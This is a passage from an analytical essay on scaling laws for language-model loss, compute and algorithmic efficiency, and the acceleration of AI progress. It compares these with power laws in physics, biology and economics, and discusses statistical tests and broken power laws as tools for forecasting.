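However, o1 and o3 are the only models in the table that OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. Among the other four, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, models with lower loss score higher on Epoch's index. Four models are too few to fit a reliable curve, and GPT-3.5's score has a wide margin of error, but the order is what one would expect from Kaplan's case for loss as a research tool. Du and colleagues likewise found that models trained by the same method had similar scores when their losses were equal. Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but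 no upper bound, since later training can add to them.

### What the unknown floor hides

Pachocki also points out that nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test text. He expects that as loss approaches this minimum, smaller falls will bring larger gains in intelligence. This is plausible, because a fall of a given size then removes a larger share of what a better model could still learn, but nobody has measured how gains in intelligence relate to falls in loss.

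Any calculation about OpenAI's curve depends heavily on the floor. The next table uses two floors chosen only for illustration. It also assumes that the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −1/6, the value Liu and Gore derived, although the exponent for code may differ. A fall to 0.69 would bring a model to the middle of Pachocki's next range.

| | Floor of 0.5 | Floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
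| Reducible loss removed from 0.91 to 0.76 | 37% | 48% |
| Compute needed for that fall | 15 times | 53 times |
| Reducible loss removed from 0.76 to 0.69 | 27% | 44% |
| Compute needed for that fall | 6.6 times | 32 times |

Raising the assumed floor by only 0.1 means the next step takes almost five times as much compute. The published losses are all compatible with either floor. OpenAI could narrow the range of possible floors by fitting a power law with a floor to a series of models with the same design and data, as it did for GPT-4. Its curve over the years can't be used for this because the models differ in too many other ways.

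### From compute to calendar time

A scaling law relates loss to compute, so forecasting loss for a particular year also requires knowing how quickly compute will grow and how quickly developers will find ways to use it more efficiently. The latter is called algorithmic progress. Multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency gives effective compute, the amount that an older method would have needed for the same result.

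Suppose compute grows by a factor g every year and efficiency by a factor a. The reducible loss is then multiplied each year by

(g·a)^(−1/6)

If compute grows at a constant percentage rate, a loss that follows a power law in compute falls exponentially over time, as in Sahal's identity for the costs of technologies. If that growth slows, loss falls more slowly, even though the scaling law has not changed.

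Both growth rates are uncertain. Sevilla and Roldán's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) gives an estimate for leading models that may be too high for some recent ones. Faisal reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10²³ in 2022. Fivefold yearly growth from there would have reached 3.7 × 10²⁶ by 2026, while 3.6-fold growth would have reached 10²⁶. The largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure doesn't cover every model Anthropic released that year.

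Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis for Epoch's index, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. It measured the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability score, so the estimate can include gains from reinforcement learning that leave the loss unchanged. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), used loss itself and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 5.3.

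| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | None | 24% |
| 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 36% |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 43% |
| 3.6-fold | 6-fold | 40% |

Such a forecast would have been badly wrong for OpenAI's curve. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of 0.91. A forecaster who assumed fivefold growth in compute and no gain in efficiency would have predicted a loss of 0.70 for December 2025 if the floor is 0.5, or 0.75 if it is 0.6. Assuming any gain in efficiency would have lowered the prediction further. But GPT-5.2, released that month, had a loss not much below GPT-4's.

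This doesn't contradict the scaling law, because OpenAI chose how much compute to put into pretraining each model. GPT-4.5 was larger and did have a lower loss. Mowshowitz infers that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length.

The loss then fell to about 0.76 in less than a year. If the floor is between 0.5 and 0.6, effective compute had to increase 15 to 53 times, according to the table of floors. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems doing some of the research. A straight line fitted to the years before 2026 would have missed this fall. Someone extrapolating from 2026 alone might mistake the results of several years of investment for a new permanent rate.

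### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that efficiency improved by a total factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models performed, they could explain a factor of less than 10 of this. They estimated from other work that further innovations contributed less than another factor of 10.

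Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. In their experiments, the two designs had different exponents, so the advantage of transformers grew with compute. With this effect included, they could account for a gain of 6,930 times. Many of the other innovations they tested made little difference to scaling.

It is easy to see why a different exponent has this effect. If the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−p) and the new one's as C^(−q), then matching the new method requires the old one to use compute proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so it is proportional to

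C^(q/p − 1)

With p = 0.15 and q = 0.18, the gain grows by a factor of 2.5 with every hundredfold increase in compute. If p and q are equal, the gain stays constant, as the usual definition of effective compute assumes.

Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lowered the coefficient without changing the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues' result suggests that this is common but not universal. Their result also means that the growth rates of compute and efficiency in a forecast aren't independent. Part of the efficiency gain at the frontier may come from applying existing methods to more compute, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing. Small models would have gained much less over the same years than the headline rate implies.

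### How reinforcement learning scales

Since loss omits reinforcement learning, a forecast of abilities needs a separate law for it. Khatri and colleagues looked for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. They trained language models mainly on mathematical problems and fitted the share of new problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

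R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_m/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning only, R₀ is the score before that training begins, and A is the upper limit of the score. C_m is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

If a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1, it scores 24% at a tenth of C_m, 40% at C_m and 56% at ten times C_m. Another tenfold increase adds only about 3 points.

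The curve has a characteristic scale, C_m, so it isn't a power law as a whole. Far beyond C_m, however, the distance from the ceiling is approximately

(A − R₀)·(C_m/C)^B

which is a power law. This has the same form as the reducible loss, with a ceiling in place of the floor. The practical difference is that a test score can approach its ceiling within one training run, while pretraining loss has kept falling over many orders of magnitude.

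Khatri and colleagues found that many choices in the training method changed mainly how efficiently a model approached its ceiling. Some also changed the ceiling, so a method that led early on could end up behind. With a stable method, they could predict the later part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its earlier part. This forecast covered a much smaller increase in compute than the forecast of GPT-4's loss did.

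They also found a higher ceiling for a larger model. Pretraining may therefore limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, which would help reconcile Pachocki's emphasis on loss with the scores of o1 and o3. The fitted ceilings apply to particular models, tasks and methods, and developers change all three from one generation of models to the next, so the ceilings don't show where progress will stop.

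### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. According to Epoch AI, the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Progress also accelerated by 40% from October 2024 on a separate measure, the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that a model can complete about half the time.

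The newer rate of 15 points a year fits later data. Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025 with 154.0. At that rate, the best score in early June 2026 would be 162.3, and Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, a score of 162.5. The match is partly luck, because the margin of error is about 3 points either way.

The size of the acceleration is less certain than this success might suggest. Scores from before 2023 have wide error margins, so the earlier rate is uncertain. The method also fits a single date for the change in rate, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. Each point on the index is a fixed step on an S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed, and stretching the upper part of the scale would change the apparent rate. The time horizon uses different units, but both measures rely on benchmarks, so similar errors could affect both.

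In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported a further acceleration at Anthropic. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. More broadly, it judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

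EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods produced estimates of the acceleration from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. METR thought that AI systems might account for about 80% of the current acceleration by speeding up research, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the amount. METR also warned that developers may have fitted their models too closely to the benchmarks, and that Anthropic's earlier growth had been comparatively slow, which makes the later growth look faster.

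Epoch's public scores up to June 2026 show no such second acceleration. The two findings may be compatible, because METR included unreleased models and data up to October, and one company can speed up by catching up with others. Improvement on clearly defined tests may also differ from improvement on open-ended work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

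Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of the conclusions and accepts that the removals make them harder to verify. He argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers speed up.

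## What the power laws share, where they differ and how far each can be extended

Data on magnets, mammals, cities, words, factories and language models all form roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes. The table compares these lines and the explanations for them. Its third column shows how many factors of ten the data cover on the horizontal axis.

| Relation | Exponent | Factors of ten | Proposed mechanism | Derived or fitted | Known limit |
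|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetisation and distance below the critical temperature | 0.33 | A few | Fluctuations of every size | Derived, and measurements agree | Size of the sample |
| Metabolic rate and body mass, mammals | About 0.7 | 5 or more | Heat loss, or branching vessels | Derived as 2/3 or 3/4, but neither fits exactly | Slope rises with mass |
| City output and population | 1 to 1.15 | About 2 | More meetings between people | Mostly fitted | Depends on where the city ends |
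| Word frequency and rank | About −1 | About 3 | Several rivals | Derived in several ways | Fails for rare words |
| Unit cost and cumulative production | −0.07 to −0.85 | Varies | Trial and error | Fitted for each product | Some costs level off or rise |
| Total language-model loss and compute | −0.05 | 8 | None for the total | Fitted | Entropy of the text |
| Reducible loss and compute | −0.15 to −0.18 | 2 each in parameters and tokens | Fine resolution, rare skills or overlapping features | Fitted, and several theories come close | Unknown |

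A derived exponent agrees closely with careful measurements only for magnets and fluids. The other power laws differ in their exponents, in the range over which they hold and in what would make them break down. They may also differ in cause, because several general mechanisms can produce a power law.

### A system that loses its scale

Any relation without a characteristic scale must be a power law. Newman uses a grid of squares to show how a system can lose its characteristic scale. He colours each square at random with probability p and calls each group of touching coloured squares a cluster. At p = 0.3 the clusters are small, and at p = 0.9 nearly all the coloured squares belong to one cluster that crosses the grid. In between, at p = 0.5927, the average cluster size becomes infinite on an infinite grid. The average is still infinite when measured in larger blocks of squares, so the large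 clusters look the same at both scales and their sizes follow a power law.

Someone has to set p to exactly the right value, as with the temperature of a magnet. In Drossel and Schwabl's model forest, the density adjusts itself. Trees sprout on random squares, and lightning occasionally burns a whole cluster of adjacent trees. Growth raises the density when the forest is sparse, and fires lower it when the forest is dense. This keeps the forest near the critical density, where fires of all sizes occur.

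This route fits magnets and fluids. Newman thinks that most power laws found in data probably have other causes.

### Growth by percentages

An investment gains or loses some percentage each year, so its final value is the starting value times a long series of random factors. The logarithm of the value is a sum of random numbers, and such sums approach a bell curve. The value itself then has a log-normal distribution, which on logarithmic axes is a parabola:

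ln p(x) = −(ln x)²/(2σ²) + (μ/σ² − 1)·ln x + constant

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. A short piece of a parabola looks straight, and a larger σ makes the straight-looking piece longer. In Newman's example, multiplying 100 random numbers that each change the product by about a factor of e gives σ = 10, and the curve looks straight over more than four orders of magnitude.

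This process produces a true power law if we make one small change and set a minimum that the value can't fall below. In *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, Mitzenmacher traces the argument over whether incomes follow a power law or a lognormal distribution back to at least the 1950s, and finds the same argument in biology, chemistry and astronomy. The argument recurs because almost identical models lead to either distribution.

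### Exponential growth that stops at random

Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, explain power laws with things that grow exponentially and stop at random times:

1. Suppose that something starts at size 1 and reaches size e^(bt) after time t.
2. Suppose that the chance that it is still growing at time t is e^(−at).
3. To exceed size x, it has to keep growing for a time of ln x/b.
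4. The chance of this is e^(−a·ln x/b), which equals x^(−a/b).

If towns grow by 2% a year and each has a 2% chance per year of ceasing to grow, the two rates are equal and the share of towns larger than x is proportional to 1/x, which is Auerbach's rule for German cities. Reed and Hughes also apply the idea to incomes, internet files, biological groups and gene families.

The power law comes from combining two exponentials so that time drops out. Sahal's identity for the cost of technologies does the same with exponentially falling costs and exponentially growing production. Miller's explanation of Zipf's law also combines two exponentials. If a monkey hits typewriter keys at random, the number of possible words rises exponentially with their length while the frequency of each one falls exponentially, and together these give roughly Zipf's law. Newman objects that word lengths in *Moby Dick*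 look nothing like this.

### The rich get richer

In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule wanted to explain why a few genera of plants have very many species while most have only a few. In Yule's model, large genera grow faster because they have more species that can split in two. Researchers now call this preferential attachment. A version that follows only the averages is short:

1. Suppose that m species join existing genera for each new genus that starts. When there are n genera, there are about n(m + 1) species.
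2. Every species is equally likely to split, so a genus with k species grows at the rate dk/dn = m·k/(n(m + 1)).
3. A genus that started when there were i genera therefore has k = (n/i)^(m/(m+1)) species.
4. It has more than k species only if i is below n·k^(−(1+1/m)). The share of genera with more than k species is therefore k^(−(1+1/m)).

For flowering plants m is about 2, which makes this exponent −1.5, or −2.5 on a graph of how common each size is. Willis and Yule had measured 2.5 ± 0.1, without the minus sign. Newman thinks the close match is probably luck, because the model leaves out extinction.

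Herbert Simon extended the model in 1955 to cities, incomes, scientific papers and words. According to Newman, it is now the most widely accepted explanation for the distributions of citations, city populations and incomes. But it is very flexible. A new paper has no citations to attract others, so the model includes an extra constant that lets the paper gain its first ones, and the choice of constant changes the exponent. Fitting the data on citations takes a constant of about 8.6, while fitting the data on links to websites takes one a fifth of the average number of links per site.

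The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had already derived Zipf's law from a different assumption, that a language conveys as much information as possible for the effort of using it. Simon and Mandelbrot attacked each other's derivations in a series of six papers. Miller's monkey is a third explanation for the same power law.

### Averaging many errors

The average of n independent errors of typical size s has a squared error of s²/n. This averaging explanation fits a program that learns a random walk by counting and, according to Liu and colleagues, the similar layers of a language model.

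Averaging always gives an exponent of −1 for the squared error, so it can't explain on its own why language-model loss falls so slowly with data. It also stops working when the errors have something in common. If a share r of the squared error is the same in every case, the average has a squared error of

s²·(r + (1 − r)/n)

and can't fall below r·s². With r at 1%, half of the error that remains at n = 100 is shared, and more averaging will not remove it.

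The three routes based on growth explain how common each size is. They don't link two measured quantities, so they can't directly explain metabolic rates, the output of cities or loss curves. They matter for a language model only if the power law in the frequency of words or skills leads to a power law in the loss.

### How many power laws survive a test

Data can look straight on logarithmic axes without following a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 numbers each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight. Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent. When they fitted one to a histogram of 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, they got about 1.4, and the mistake was not apparent from the error bars.

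They proposed a stricter test:

1. Find the size above which the data are closest to a power law, and estimate the exponent from the data above it.
2. Draw a few thousand artificial datasets from that power law, and count how many lie further from their own best fit than the real data do. If only 10% or fewer do, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal, by calculating how probable each makes the data.

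They applied it to 24 datasets that others had described as following power laws. Seventeen passed the second step and seven failed. Here are six of the 24.

| Data | Points above the cutoff | Artificial sets with a worse fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 49% | Convincing |
| Populations of US cities | 580 | 76% | Possible, but so is a log-normal |
| Deaths in wars | 70 | 20% | Possible, but so is a log-normal |
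| Forest fires | 521 | 5% | Rejected |
| Wealth of the richest Americans | 302 | Under 1% | Rejected |
| Californian earthquakes | 11,697 | Under 1% | Rejected |

Clauset and colleagues found a power law truly convincing only for the word counts, and even there the direct comparison with a log-normal was inconclusive. They ruled out a log-normal for only one of the 24 datasets, the sizes of files sent over the web.

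A data set can pass the test simply because it is too small to reveal a difference, as may be the case with the 70 wars. It can also fail because its power law has a cut-off, meaning that the very largest events are rarer than a pure power law predicts, as they must be in any finite system. A power law with a cut-off fits earthquakes and forest fires much better than a pure one. Drossel and Schwabl's model forest also has a cut-off, because no fire can be larger than the grid, so the test rejects a pure power law for fires without ruling out the model's mechanism.

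Stumpf and Porter went further in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012), arguing that even a statistically sound power law means little without a mechanism to support it. Broido and Clauset's *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019) tested almost 1,000 networks, including many of a kind that researchers had assumed to follow a power law in the number of links per node. Strong evidence for a power law was rare, and a log-normal fitted most networks as well or better. Still, Altmann observes that the number of claimed power laws keeps growing. No test is perfect, and *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns that several other curves can pass for a power law over part of their range.

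### Which tests apply to loss curves

The first two steps of the test need many independent values of one quantity, such as the populations of cities. A loss curve instead pairs model sizes with losses, and the researchers chose the sizes, so these steps don't apply to it. Nor do they apply to metabolic rates or city output. They do apply to the frequencies that some theories of loss start from. The word counts in *Moby Dick* pass the test, but Barkeshli and colleagues found that the chances of one token following another in web text follow a broken power law, whose slope changes partway through its range. A theory that assumes a single exponent for all the patterns in text may therefore be too simple.

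The third step, comparison with alternatives, carries over well. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponentials, but outperforming an exponential is a weak test. Comparison with the Farseer formula, whose exponent changes with model size, is a stronger test, and that formula made better forecasts than the Chinchilla formula.

Stumpf and Porter also suggested a rule of thumb that a power law should cover at least two factors of ten on both axes. Metabolic rate meets this standard easily. Kaplan and colleagues' loss curve covers eight factors of ten in compute, but the loss falls only 2.5-fold over that range. With an exponent of −0.05, meeting the standard would take 40 factors of ten in compute. The rule is too strict for such shallow curves, but a small vertical range does leave room for other formulas to fit the data.

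Clauset and colleagues explain that the choice of formula matters because two curves that look the same within the data can give enormously different predictions beyond it. AI researchers can test such predictions by training a larger model, which gives them an advantage over people who study wars or cities. OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's loss is better evidence that a power law can be extended than a close fit to old data is.

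### From resemblance to forecast

The power laws found in physics, biology and economics may seem to be a reason to expect the power law for language model loss to continue. They have often held over many factors of ten, and the loss has followed its own power law over eight factors of ten in compute. A power law also has no characteristic scale, so its form doesn't indicate where it should stop.

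Simon and colleagues list neural scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Hooke and Ohm as simple regularities that came before or alongside a deeper theory. They use this to argue that a theory of deep learning is on its way. They don't claim that the curves will go on forever, and they add that every branch of physics breaks down outside some range.

I think the main reason to expect the power law for loss to continue is how long it has already held. A trend that has held over eight factors of ten is more likely to continue for another than one that has held over two. Power laws in magnets and mammals add very little support, because the same mathematical form can have different causes. Three people can explain Zipf's law in three ways, so a straight line that fits both elephants and mice is weak evidence about a neural network.

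The lack of a scale is also weaker evidence than it seems that a power law will continue, because it describes only the measured range. A curve with a floor looks almost scale-free until it gets close to the floor. The famous power laws are also a biased sample, like the technologies in the cost forecasts, since a line that bends early rarely becomes famous. If the other cases do count as evidence, they are evidence for limits as well as for continued scaling, because nearly every one in the table has a known limit.

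### Where the curve should bend

A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it (Hooke's law) until the force is too large. Measurements from gentle pulls would fall on a straight line, and no number of them would show where the line ends, but an engineer who knows the metal could work that out.

The mechanisms proposed for language models make similar predictions, except about how the power law ends. If the loss comes from overlapping features, the power law in width should end when a model is about as wide as its vocabulary. If the loss comes from the spectrum of the data, it should fall faster once the model has learned the last pattern. If only the entropy of text remains, the curve should flatten.

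Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer a simple way to work out one kind of bend. As in Hutter's and Michaud and colleagues' theories, a model learns patterns in order of frequency, and the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to k^(−α). Each resource limits how far down the list the model can get, and the scarcest one determines the loss:

reducible loss ≈ the largest of the losses due to limited parameters, data and training time

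If α = 1.35, a model that has room for a million patterns and learns each from a single example needs about 400 million examples to reach the millionth pattern. Until then, the loss falls as D^−0.26. After that, more data doesn't reduce it. If the model needs to see each pattern ten times, the slope is the same but the curve flattens at about 4 billion examples. So a forecaster can't work out where the curve will flatten from the exponent alone, even if the exponent is correct.

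Zou and colleagues also use this rule to reconcile Kaplan and colleagues' advice with Chinchilla's, treating each as right for a different bottleneck. This explanation seems unnecessary, since Porian and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to differences in method.

### Power laws with breaks

Without an agreed mechanism, a forecaster can at least use a formula that allows bends. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed one from astrophysics. It joins several power laws smoothly. With a single break, it is

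y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where a is the floor and d is the position of the break. Far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is −c₀. Far above d, the bracket adds another power law and the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). A small f makes the break sharp and a large f makes it gradual. Every further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

A negative c₁ can make the curve turn upwards, which lets the formula describe double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as the model or its training data grows. An ordinary power law with a floor can't do this, because it only moves in one direction.

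Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to results from smaller models or datasets and compared its forecasts for larger ones with those of four simpler formulas. It gave the best forecast on 69% of the image-classification tasks, against 14% for the next best formula, and on 75% of the language tasks. In one test on recognising bird species, its typical error was about 2%, compared with 9% for a plain power law.

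These are good results, and the formula's extra constants can't explain them, because they concern data outside the fit. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit any smooth curve with enough breaks, but they usually needed only a few. But most of their graphs show the region around one break, so the fitted data often contained some sign of that break.

A sharp break at a larger scale would be invisible in the earlier data. If c₀ is 0.1, c₁ is 0.2, f is 0.1 and the floor is zero, the curve is only 1.4% below the original straight line at the break, and about 0.002% below it at half that scale. At a hundred times the scale of the break, the true value is 60% below the line. No one could have estimated c₁ or d from the earlier data, however good the formula.

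A single best-fitting curve doesn't show how uncertain an extrapolation is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) lists the broken power law among existing methods that give only one curve, and proposes estimating a range of possible continuations instead. A range is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model, though it still depends on which kinds of bend in the curve the forecaster considered possible beforehand.
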